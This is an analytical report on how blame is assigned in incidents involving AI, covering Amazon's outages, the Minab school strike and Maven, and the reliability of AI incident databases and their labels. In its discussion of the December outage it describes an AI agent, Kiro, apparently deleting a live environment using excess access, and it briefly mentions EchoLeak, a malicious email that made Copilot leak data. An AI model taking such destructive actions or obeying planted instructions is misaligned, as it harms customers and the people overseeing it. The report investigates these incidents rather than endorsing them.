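The same dispute soon arose over Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week. In one, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon attributed this to an erroneous code deployment.

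Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. A briefing note written beforehand described a "trend of incidents" since the third quarter of 2025 with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single error affected a large part of the business. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. According to Tom's Hardware, it also listed engineers' use of generative AI tools before Amazon had fully worked out how to use them safely.

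Someone reportedly deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg writes that the Financial Times saw both versions of the note, and Nolan cites a CNBC report of the same deletion. Neither article gives a reason for it. The line may have been a mistaken first guess, or true but embarrassing. An early draft is weaker evidence than a finished investigation, but its author presumably knew more about the incidents than any reporter did.

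Amazon published its second rebuttal on 11 March, objecting to the suggestion that AI-written code had caused several outages. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools "in any way", and that none involved AI-written code. It also said the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial assertions, but the post does not identify the corrections.

Both statements could be true without contradicting the deleted line. The note was about a trend over several months, while Amazon was describing outages from a single week. "AI-assisted changes" is also a much wider category than "AI-written code", because an engineer who asks an AI tool what to do and then types the commands has made an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code.

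The one incident that did involve AI, on Amazon's account, had four links.

| Link | What might have broken the chain |
|---|---|
| A page on an internal wiki went out of date | Somebody updates or removes the page |
| An AI tool inferred inaccurate advice from it | The tool checks the page's age or consults another source |
| An engineer followed the advice | The engineer opens the page or asks a colleague |
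| Amazon's systems let the error spread more widely than they should have | A limit on how much one change can affect |

Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed an "engineering team user error" and the systems that let it spread. This leaves out the second link in the chain, the tool's advice. If the engineer would not have made the change without that advice, the advice passes the but-for test as clearly as the engineer's decision to follow it.

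The replacement comparison gives less reason to blame the tool here than it did in December, because an engineer who had read the outdated wiki page directly might well have made the same mistake. If so, the wiki would be the main thing to fix, and a better model might not have helped.

That answer could change depending on two missing details: what the page said and whether it showed the date of its last edit. Amazon said that the tool *inferred* the advice, so the page may not have contained it, and a careful reader might have drawn a different conclusion. If the page showed the date and the tool left it out, the engineer lost a warning that they would have seen on the page itself.

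Amazon's engineers sometimes treat bad documentation as part of an AI problem. In Somarouthu's account, when an engineer corrects the alarm-investigating agent, the agent also fixes the document that caused the mistake. The team sees documentation as part of what makes the agent work, and errors in it as a source of the agent's errors.

Quinn thinks Amazon's public rebuttals are more revealing than the outages. He cannot recall AWS previously demanding that the Financial Times correct its coverage of a routine disruption, and he accuses Amazon of protecting its AI's reputation over that of its engineers. He is a sharp critic of the company, and newspapers seldom publish a claim like this for it to rebut. But his complaint fits the wording of both posts, which put "user error" first even though they also describe failures in Amazon's own controls.

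Amazon again responded with more checks. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical retail systems. During the reset, engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says the aim was to add "controlled friction" to changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The reset and the denial are consistent if the reviews applied to every change, with or without AI.

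### Sorting the causes and finding the evidence

Ezell and colleagues designed their framework for incidents like the December outage. Its three groups of causes (system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors) form a chain, so an investigator doesn't have to choose between user error and AI error. In the March incident, the tool may only have given advice, so the framework fits less naturally, but the same groups are still useful.

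| Group | December 2025: possible causes | March 2026: possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training that favours clean rebuilds; standing instructions with no rule about live systems; a faulty approval step | No mechanism for checking the age of a source |
| Contextual factors | Excessive access; a vague request; nothing to show that the environment was live | An outdated wiki page |
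| Cognitive errors | Choosing deletion without considering a smaller repair | Drawing a conclusion from misleading information |

Amazon offered excessive access and outdated information as alternative explanations to AI error. Ezell and colleagues list both as contextual factors in their framework, so they treat them as ordinary causes of incidents with AI agents.

The framework also divides cognitive errors into four kinds, each of which would lead to a different repair. Kiro might have failed to detect that the environment was live (observation). It might have detected that but not recognised that deleting the environment would cut off customers (understanding). It might have recognised the risk but never considered a less disruptive fix (decision-making). Or it might have had a reasonable plan but carried out the rebuild badly (action execution). Ezell and colleagues use these terms to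 describe an agent's behaviour and do not assume that it thinks like a person.

All of this is still guesswork without Amazon's records. Ezell and colleagues had the same difficulty with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. From public information they could list plausible causes but not establish why the assistant complied. They specify the kinds of records that investigators need, and for the December outage the most useful would be these:

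| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The engineer's instructions to Kiro | Whether the engineer asked for a rebuild or a small repair |
| The information Kiro received, and its reasoning trace (the working it writes out before acting) | Whether it had evidence that the environment was live, and whether it considered alternatives |
| Kiro's settings and its requests for approval | Whether it asked before deleting, and who agreed |
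| The commands it sent and the replies from AWS, with times | Whether it deleted the environment at all, and why recovery took so long |
| The history of the misconfigured role | Who granted the extra access, when, and who else had it |
| The version of Kiro and its recent changes | Whether an update had altered its behaviour |

For the March incident, investigators would need the wiki page's edit history, the tool's exact answer and any sources it cited, and a record of how the engineer's change spread.

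Kiro's reasoning trace may show that it considered a smaller repair and rejected it, but Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. The commands and approval records are harder to dispute.

Companies may also delete such logs before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's default of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days. Records kept only that long would have been gone when the Financial Times published its story, about two months after the outage. Amazon probably kept more than that, since it reportedly wrote an internal postmortem and has a long-standing review process called Correction of Error. Detailed logging is feasible, since Somarouthu's team records every step its agent takes and links each claim to the query behind it.

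Even complete logs would show only what Kiro did, while Amazon's argument is about what someone else would have done in its place. Investigators could test that argument by giving the same task, in a copy of the environment, to Kiro several times and to engineers with the same permissions and information. If most of the engineers also deleted the environment, Amazon would have good grounds for saying AI made little difference.

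## The strike on a school in Minab, 2026: AI, old data or the people who approved it

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 deaths, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same figures. It said a US strike with two cruise missiles had hit the school, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

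The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. The building had once belonged to the base, and US target records reportedly still listed it as part of the base. Outdated information was also part of Amazon's March outage, but here it passed through several agencies, AI software and an unknown number of officers before anyone fired.

### How the blame moved

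People suspected AI early on, partly because Anthropic and the Pentagon had argued publicly about military uses of Claude days before the strike. The US military uses Claude inside the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by the data-analysis company Palantir. According to AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing*, the local American news site This Week in Worcester reported on 6 March that an AI program had flagged the school's position from archived intelligence. Gizmodo described "widespread speculation" that AI might be to blame.

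Whose missiles had hit the school was still in dispute. Reuters reported on 5 March that an internal military investigation had found US forces likely responsible, according to a later article, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). On 7 March, President Trump blamed Iran without giving evidence.

The first detailed explanation came on 11 March, from unnamed US officials and others familiar with the investigation's preliminary findings. They told the New York Times (2026) that officers at US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war, had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame, but the officials thought this unlikely and said the cause was probably human error. On the same day, *US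 may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) cited two unnamed sources who said the military appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence.

On the record, the Pentagon said only that it was investigating. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred questions about AI's role to Centcom, which declined to comment.

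A week later, Albergotti (2026) put the blame more firmly on people in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by the news site Semafor. He faulted the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. His sources for this claim were former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, all unnamed. He also quoted Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme. Shanahan's on-the-record comments were about the future balance between people and machines, so they don't support the claim about Minab.

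By then, some critics of AI had shifted their attention from Claude to Maven. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, published by heise online, reported that a chatbot like Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target, contrary to widespread early reports. According to Air Force Times, more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether it used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target.

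Later reports said that one of the analysts had in fact noticed that the site had changed. The Los Angeles Times found that an analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to the summary in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In July an unnamed US official gave a similar account in Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, saying that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that other agencies and staffs did not learn enough about it.

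In September Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. The officials named flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as causes, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Six months earlier, officials had called AI an unlikely cause. The two accounts can both be true, because software that had no part in creating a false record can still make people less likely to check it.

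The headlines were less careful. Erfan's mentions only AI, although his article describes three failures that compounded each other. The headline of *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, from the French technology site Developpez.com, translates as "Pentagon investigators say Palantir's AI is behind" the strike, but the article's summary lists the other causes too. The headline from China's state broadcaster, CCTV, was closer to what Bloomberg's sources had said. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) means roughly "Pentagon investigators: a series of US mistakes led to the attack on an Iranian primary school".

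### An unpublished investigation

The Pentagon has confirmed none of these explanations. Airwars notes that, as of June 2026, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, later denied that US weapons had hit 38 other damaged schools and health facilities in Iran, but his denial left out Minab, according to a separate Airwars (2026) record. Trump told reporters in the summer that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States was responsible.

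The AP contrasts this with a US strike that killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021. In that case, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and describe what had happened. Democratic senators demanded the Minab findings on 13 July. CNN reported the same month that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In a letter to Hegseth on 8 October, the Office of Representative Crow (2026) complained that the Pentagon had neither acknowledged responsibility nor released its findings.

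A week later, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the nearly finished report would be withheld at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). By early December, there was still no sign that the Pentagon had published it.

Everything known about the cause therefore comes from people who may have their own reasons for talking. Intelligence officials might prefer to blame software or a rushed headquarters, while officers there might prefer to blame old intelligence. Iran has an obvious interest too. In November its government again accused the United States of using Maven and Claude in the war (*Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War*, International Business Times, 2026) and said it had submitted evidence on Minab to courts in the US and four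 European countries (*Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack*, PressTV, 2026). PressTV is Iranian state media.

Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence separated the school from the base by 2016. The nearby watchtowers had also been removed, three public entrances had been opened, a sports field had been marked out and the walls had been painted blue and pink. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from as early as 2017, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Whoever was at fault, the information needed to avoid the strike had been available for about nine years.

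### From a site record to an approved target

The reports broadly agree on how a building becomes a target, and most of the process is older than AI. It centres on MIDB, a DIA database built in the 1980s that still depends heavily on people typing in data. According to The Decoder, its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

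Centcom keeps its own list of possible targets in Iran, compiled over decades and subject to review by military lawyers. Albergotti's sources thought the Minab compound was probably on it. Maven helps staff turn such information into an attack plan. In March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture. Maven also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to carry out the strike, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Albergotti writes that Maven can suggest targets and help rank them.

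| Step | What reportedly went wrong | Where the account comes from |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst notices that the site has changed | The 2019 note stays in a tool with no link to the target database | The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times; an unnamed official quoted by Associated Press |
| The DIA maintains the site's record | The record still labels the school a military target | Unnamed officials quoted by The New York Times |
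| Analysts build the target list | They miss changes in satellite images and public information about the school | Unnamed sources quoted by Albergotti |
| Maven proposes targets for the first day | It recommends the site, and some Centcom staff trust its recommendations too much | EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Staff check the target | Nobody catches the old data, and no civilian-harm specialist reviews the site | The New York Times; Erfan, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
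| Somebody approves the strike | None of these accounts names this person or describes what they saw | |

The first two steps have the strongest support because several news organisations reported them separately, though their sources may overlap. They also easily meet the but-for test. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have been removed from the target list if anyone had identified it as a school.

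The reports differ slightly about what the analyst wrote in 2019. The AP's source said the analyst had identified the building as a school, while according to The Decoder's summary, the analyst flagged changes at the site. If the note contained the word "school", a simple link between the two systems might have been enough to stop the strike, but if it only described new walls and entrances, somebody would still have had to work out what they meant.

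Officials had several later chances to catch the mistake. According to The New York Times, intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. US doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone at Centcom started it. According to Albergotti, human reviewers would also have looked at each target in the final 24 to 48 hours. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images, but nobody has reported whether they did.

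Officials have stressed that people made the final decision. Cooper said that US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" but that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. David Petraeus, a retired general with no reported role in the inquiry, also said in October that he believed a human had made the decision. Human approval rules out an autonomous attack, which nobody had credibly alleged. It explains little about the cause, because an officer who saw a record marked "IRGC facility" and no recent photograph would have had little reason to refuse.

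### What staff expected Maven to catch

The most important claim about AI in Bloomberg's investigation is that Maven did not flag the intelligence about the school as outdated or inconsistent. Some Centcom staff reportedly expected it to flag such problems for possible targets, as both Erfan and CCTV relate.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has a lot to lose, since Air Force Times puts its contract for Maven at $1.3 billion. But if the contract never required Maven to check for such deficiencies, the software did what Palantir had built it to do and did not malfunction by the engineer's standard.

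The staff who expected a warning applied the other standard, like the nurse who assumes a low ranking reflects the blood test. Whether that expectation was reasonable depends on what Palantir and the Pentagon had told them. If the training material made clear that Maven used its data without checking it, those staff made a mistake, or their commanders failed to make sure they understood. If a screen showed a recommended target without dating the evidence behind it, the design encouraged the mistake. No published account describes the training or the screen.

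After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that contributed to the deaths. The new features suggest that the check was technically possible, which weakens any claim that only people could have caught the error, but as with Amazon's new safeguards, they do not prove that the old version was defective. By November Palantir was making civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

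The check's effectiveness would have depended on which defect it had to find. Maven could not have found the 2019 note unless someone had connected it to the tool that held the note. If the record included the date of the latest image, Maven could have compared that date with the current one. But given the state of the database, a warning on every old record might have flagged much of the list, and busy staff would have learned to click past it.

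Even so, a manual check of the flagged sites may have been feasible. Suppose 400 of the first 1,000 targets had records more than five years old, and an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare each site with a recent photograph. The checks would take 100 hours, or two hours each for 50 analysts. These figures are invented, but The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands. On these assumptions, the obstacle would have been the schedule or the lack of a rule requiring the check.

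Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than people can, and that even an internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of an AI system told to look for schools. In Bloomberg's account, the system in use passed on a false label as a recommendation. The two accounts could both be correct if staff relied on Maven for a check it did not perform and never requested the image comparison that would have helped. Evidence from an earlier conflict also counts against assuming that more AI means fewer mistakes. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars of early military use of Maven in Somalia, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

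The replacement comparison has a historical precedent in a 1999 airstrike on Belgrade, which resulted from a mistake that required no modern AI. The CIA had used old maps to identify a building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. The New York Times compares the two cases and writes that military planners in 1999 had assumed the CIA had verified the site. In Minab, some staff seem to have made a similar assumption about a program.

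Accounts differ on what Claude did in the war. The New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest, and Albergotti says that it scans and summarises documents. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. None of them describes anything Claude produced about the school, so the original suspicion remains unsupported. But the published evidence does not rule it out, since a summary that left out a file's date could have helped to hide the problem.

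### Three database entries for one strike

The AI Incident Database added the strike between May and July, judging by the range of incident numbers in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). By then, officials had attributed the strike to human error, but Bloomberg had not yet published. The title of the database's entry, *Incident 1492*, is suitably cautious, describing Maven as a "purportedly AI-enabled targeting system" that was "reportedly implicated". The entry's description mentions that the military may have relied on outdated data.

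Further down, a machine-generated classification lists AI as the main cause and puts the strike under "lack of capability or robustness", the same category it gave the Kiro outage. The entry contains only two news reports, and the headline of one begins "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing", followed by a claim that the truth is more worrying. The label was still there on 26 August. Bloomberg's findings have since made it easier to argue that Maven contributed to the strike, but not that it was the main cause. Whether Maven lacked a capability also depends on whether anyone had asked it to check for old records.

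On 19 March, the OECD's monitor wrongly classed the strike as a hazard, its category for harm that has not happened. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* said in its summary that an AI system, "reportedly Claude", had caused the mistake and killed 165 to 180 civilians. The explanation below the classification said that "no direct harm or incident has occurred".

Most of the six articles attached to the entry concerned other matters, such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The monitor's model labelled three of them hazards and two background information, and it labelled the only article about the fatal strike an incident. The monitor probably classified the whole event as a hazard because that was the most common label. Its explanation for the event matches, word for word, the one for an article about Anthropic challenging the Pentagon in court.

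A second entry, dated 14 April, covers the school along with other strikes. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) classes the event as an incident and attributes it to Maven, which it says generated over 1,000 strike options on the first day. According to its explanation, the AI "directly contributed" to the strike. On 24 November its summary and explanation still did not mention the DIA's record or the analyst's note. The monitor therefore had one entry blaming Claude and another blaming Maven, both with more confidence than any official source has expressed.

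### The institution or the software

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that blaming AI would be a mistake even if investigators confirm that it played a part. She says the real fault is a "deeply flawed decision-making process for target selection". She compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and the 2021 Kabul strike. In both cases, she says, operators took ambiguous information as confirmation that they had a legitimate target. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents concluded that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

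The Pentagon had begun to act on such findings. In 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, partly by using AI, and it later hired about 166 people. Under Hegseth it abandoned the policies and cut the staff. The civilian-harm team at Centcom reportedly fell from more than 10 people to one full-time employee, according to Crow's letter, and a specialist centre that Congress had required went from over 30 to seven. Wes Bryant, a former employee of the centre, told the AP that the cuts stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that the military must not strike. He also said that people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date, so the problem predated the cuts, which removed some of the people trying to fix it.

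Albergotti's and Crootof's titles both absolve AI, but Albergotti's sources blame the people who examined the images, while Crootof blames the institution that decided what those people had to check and how quickly. The 2019 note supports Crootof's argument, because it shows that at least one analyst noticed the change. More attentive colleagues would not have helped if their notes had gone into the same unconnected tool.

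Calling the strike a human error, or even an institutional one, can hide what the software changed. Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), Maven has supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, yet the Pentagon has no rule that requires a pause and an independent audit after serious harm to civilians. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who said the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

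A made-up example shows why speed matters even if the software never makes an error. Suppose one target record in 500 wrongly describes a civilian building as military, and careful reviewers catch half of these. A campaign against 100 targets would hit an average of 0.1 civilian buildings by mistake. With 1,000 targets, the average rises to 1. If the faster pace also means that reviewers catch only a quarter of the bad records, it rises to 1.5. An investigator would trace each mistaken strike to an old record that a person failed to check, and would see the software's contribution only by looking at the total.

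Crootof accepts much of this. She writes that AI can magnify old sources of error and create new ones. She doesn't think keeping a human in the loop solves the problem, because of automation bias. Her example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had marked the plane with the icon of a fighter jet, and the crew trusted the icon despite contradictory data. She wants the Pentagon to redesign the whole process to allow for the weaknesses of both people and machines.

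She is probably right about who is mainly responsible. The Pentagon's leaders chose the pace of the campaign, cut the staff who might have checked the site and left a database from the 1980s at the centre of the system. Maven made that pace easier to achieve, but the leaders could have used some of the time it saved to check targets.

But "not AI" is a stronger claim than her argument needs. If the process is at fault, Maven is part of that process, and Palantir designed some of it. An inquiry that began by clearing the software might never examine whether Maven displayed the age of its evidence, or how the staff using it came to believe it would warn them. The answers could embarrass Palantir without excusing the Pentagon, which bought the system, trained the people who used it and approved the strike.

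## What a wrong attribution does to learning

After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine old intelligence. Those features help if the main problem was a program that passed on a false label. If the main problem was an analyst's note in a tool that wasn't connected to the target database, connecting the two would help more. Whoever names the cause of an incident therefore strongly influences what people fix.

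The named cause also affects who hears about the incident and what other events people look for. The night in the emergency department could produce any of these reports:

| Named cause | Likely repair | Who hears of it | What people look for next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI ranked the patient too low | The developer retrains the model | Other hospitals with the same tool | Other bad rankings |
| The blood result arrived late | The hospital fixes the laboratory feed | Hospitals with the same laboratory software, with or without AI | Other late results |
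| The nurse accepted the ranking | A manager sends her on a course | Her ward | Other mistakes by nurses |

If the hospital attributed the incident to the AI, the developer might spend months retraining a sound model while blood results kept arriving fifty minutes late. Another hospital with the same laboratory software but no AI would probably never learn that it had the same problem.

The AI Incident Database groups later events as "variants" of an earlier incident if they have similar causes, harms and systems. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would link each new report to existing incidents whose descriptions are similar in meaning. The title of the database's entry on the Spring crash still includes the claim that cruise control was on. The software might therefore match a real cruise-control failure with this crash, in which a drunk driver had pressed the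 accelerator. An engineer comparing the two would then be looking for a pattern that doesn't exist.

### How assumptions shape the findings

Investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter affect what they find. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight accident investigation manuals and found that each contained a set of such assumptions, called an accident model. All of the manuals used "complex linear models", in which several factors combine along a path from cause to effect. They generally covered people, technology, organisation and information. The causes investigators found reflected the model they used, and typically became the list of specific problems to fix.

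Forms for classifying AI incidents have the same effect. For example, the FDA's common device-problem codes do not mention AI, so counting them will not reveal any AI faults.

Even a correct finding may not lead to the matching repair. In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg and colleagues (2010) describe the ideal investigation as a rational process of identifying causes and then fixing them. Earlier researchers had attributed departures from this ideal to cognitive and political biases. Lundberg and colleagues argue that the influences are wider, and that researchers have rarely applied modern accident models to investigators' own work. An investigator, like the nurse, can be short of time or under pressure from managers.

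### The case against a single root cause

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that the choice of a "root cause" is arbitrary. An accident report usually describes a chain of events, and the investigator picks one of them, typically an operator's action or a broken part. Commercial pressure and poor design are not events, so they may never appear in the chain.

Leveson writes that operators are almost always somewhere in the chain, so an investigator can always find something they did. After enough reports that blame operators, people come to believe that operators cause most accidents. She calls the appeal of a single cause "root cause seduction", a phrase she credits to John Carroll. Finding a single cause gives people an illusion of control, and they fix a symptom.

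Her argument also applies to blaming AI. Every event in an AI incident database has an AI system in its causal chain, because the editors leave out events that don't. Anyone who searches those records for something the AI did will usually find it.

Hollnagel uses the name "Safety-I" for what he sees as the conventional approach to preventing accidents. Leveson (2020) replies in *Safety III* that his description of it bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

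People usually defend naming a root cause by saying that investigators must stop somewhere. The nurse accepted the ranking because she was busy, she was busy because the hospital was short of staff, and it was short of staff because of its budget. Following every such chain leads to causes that no hospital can change. An article from IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, notes that the people in charge often promise "to leave no stone unturned", although many factors may constrain an investigation. Deeper analysis may not be needed, either. *Accident investigation*, a paper about industries whose safety results have stopped improving, asks whether the weakness lies in the analysis of events or in how companies carry out the corrective measures.

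This is a good reason to stop looking for causes at some point, but not after finding just one. In the Tempe case, the NTSB named a probable cause and five contributing factors, and addressed none of its recommendations to safety drivers. A reasonable rule is to keep asking until further answers would no longer change the repairs. The hospital needs to know whether the blood result was stuck in its own software or the laboratory's, but probably not why the laboratory chose its software ten years ago.

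### How wrong labels distort statistics

Suppose that AI is the main cause of 30 out of 100 incidents. A classifier correctly labels 27 of those 30 (90 per cent) as AI-caused, but wrongly gives the same label to 14 of the other 70 (20 per cent). Of the 41 incidents it labels as AI-caused, 14, or about a third, are wrong.

With the same error rates, the result depends heavily on how common AI causes really are.

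| Really AI-caused, out of 100 | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled | Reported total | Share of reported total that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 67% |
| 30 | 27 | 14 | 41 | 34% |
| 60 | 54 | 8 | 62 | 13% |

The classifier's number is too high in every row, but it understates the growth. From the top row to the bottom, the true number rises sixfold, while the reported number little more than doubles.

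Wrong attribution can also make AI-caused incidents appear to increase when they haven't. Suppose the true number stays at 30, but newspapers begin to mention AI more prominently, so the classifier mislabels 30 per cent of the other incidents, up from 20. The reported total rises from 41 to 48, a 17 per cent increase caused entirely by the change in news coverage.

A statistician who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the reported share. If *r* is the reported share, *s* the share of AI-caused incidents that the classifier catches and *f* the share of other incidents that it mislabels, the true share is (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). In the original example, that is (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 0.30. But measuring *s* and *f* means comparing the labels with well-established causes, and few AI incidents have been investigated thoroughly enough to establish theirs. If *f* were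 10 per cent rather than 20, the same 41 labels would imply about 39 AI-caused incidents instead of 30.

A total can be correct even when some of the labels behind it are wrong. If a classifier missed nine of 30 real AI failures and wrongly included nine other incidents, its count would still be 30. That would be good enough for a chart, but an engineer who read those 30 cases to learn how AI fails would be misled by nine of them.

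### Published figures that depend on these records

MIT found that the share of incidents attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025, but this finding depends on labels of this kind. Counts without a causal label can mislead too. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), a marketing paper about AI in government, cites in its introduction over 370 press-reported incidents "linked to AI and algorithms" in three years, 140 of them in government. The figure comes from the AIAAIC Repository, whose definition of an incident does not require AI to have caused the harm.

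Researchers also use incident records to work out what kinds of failure exist. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) cites a taxonomy of AI system failures based on 283 publicly reported incidents and a taxonomy of privacy risks based on 321. It describes reporting bias as a limitation of this approach, which assumes that the incidents reflect real harms. That assumption may be reasonable for listing possible harms, since one good example is enough to add an item, but it is riskier for judging which failures are most common.

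Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, make claims of the second kind. They define an AI failure as unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour by an AI component that results in immediate technical harm. They assigned failure categories to all 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025, although the database requires only that an AI system be implicated. The 874 probably included the Spring crash. The two annotators agreed well (kappa of 0.71), but both would have relied on the same mistaken reports of that crash.

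The researchers put 50.3 per cent of the incidents under poor reliability or robustness and 30.9 per cent under irresponsible or unintended use. An incident could have more than one label. They compared these figures with a survey of 86 people who build software on existing AI models. The respondents rated irresponsible use the least important concern, at 4.21 out of 5, and the researchers concluded that developers pay it too little attention.

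The opposite mismatch appeared with data. Respondents gave their highest score, 4.56, to problems in the data they use to adapt a model, but only 7.6 per cent of the incidents had that label. Faults in storing and handling data accounted for another 3.1 per cent. Gao and colleagues explain that such faults are under-reported because the database mostly records what users see. This is a good explanation, but it also weakens their conclusion about irresponsible use, because irresponsible use is easy for a reporter to see. A developer who set priorities by these percentages would put data near the bottom, even though old data contributed to both the Minab strike and Amazon's March outage.

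### What developers learn from incident records

The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, where shared investigation reports have helped make flying much safer. Its intended readers included engineers, product managers and risk officers. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 associated reports. They accept that the database "falls short in its original mission" because news reports lack technical detail.

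The database's editors tried to fill the gap by asking the companies involved for public responses. Since they began doing so in 2023, only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have received one. Researchers have learned from particular subsets of incidents, such as those involving software bugs, but Richards and colleagues call this learning narrow.

Their main example of broader learning is a 2022 study by Carl Macrae of the Tempe crash, the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. He was able to identify 24 sources of risk, including structural, organisational and cultural ones, because regulators had published detailed investigation reports. Most incidents in the database lack such reports. The Tempe crash therefore differs from a typical entry more in whether anyone investigated it than in how well anyone classified it.

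Developers may not be reading incident records anyway. Gao and colleagues interviewed 16 developers and identified 15 practices for dealing with AI failures, such as testing models, filtering outputs and consulting legal teams. None of the 15 is studying past incidents at other companies. This is weak evidence, because the interviewers may not have asked about it directly. But half of the developers relied on their model suppliers to have prevented failures, and collecting user feedback was the least common of the practices covered in the survey. One interviewee admitted to dealing only with problems already noticed. Incident records could help developers prepare for unexpected ones if they described the causes well enough.

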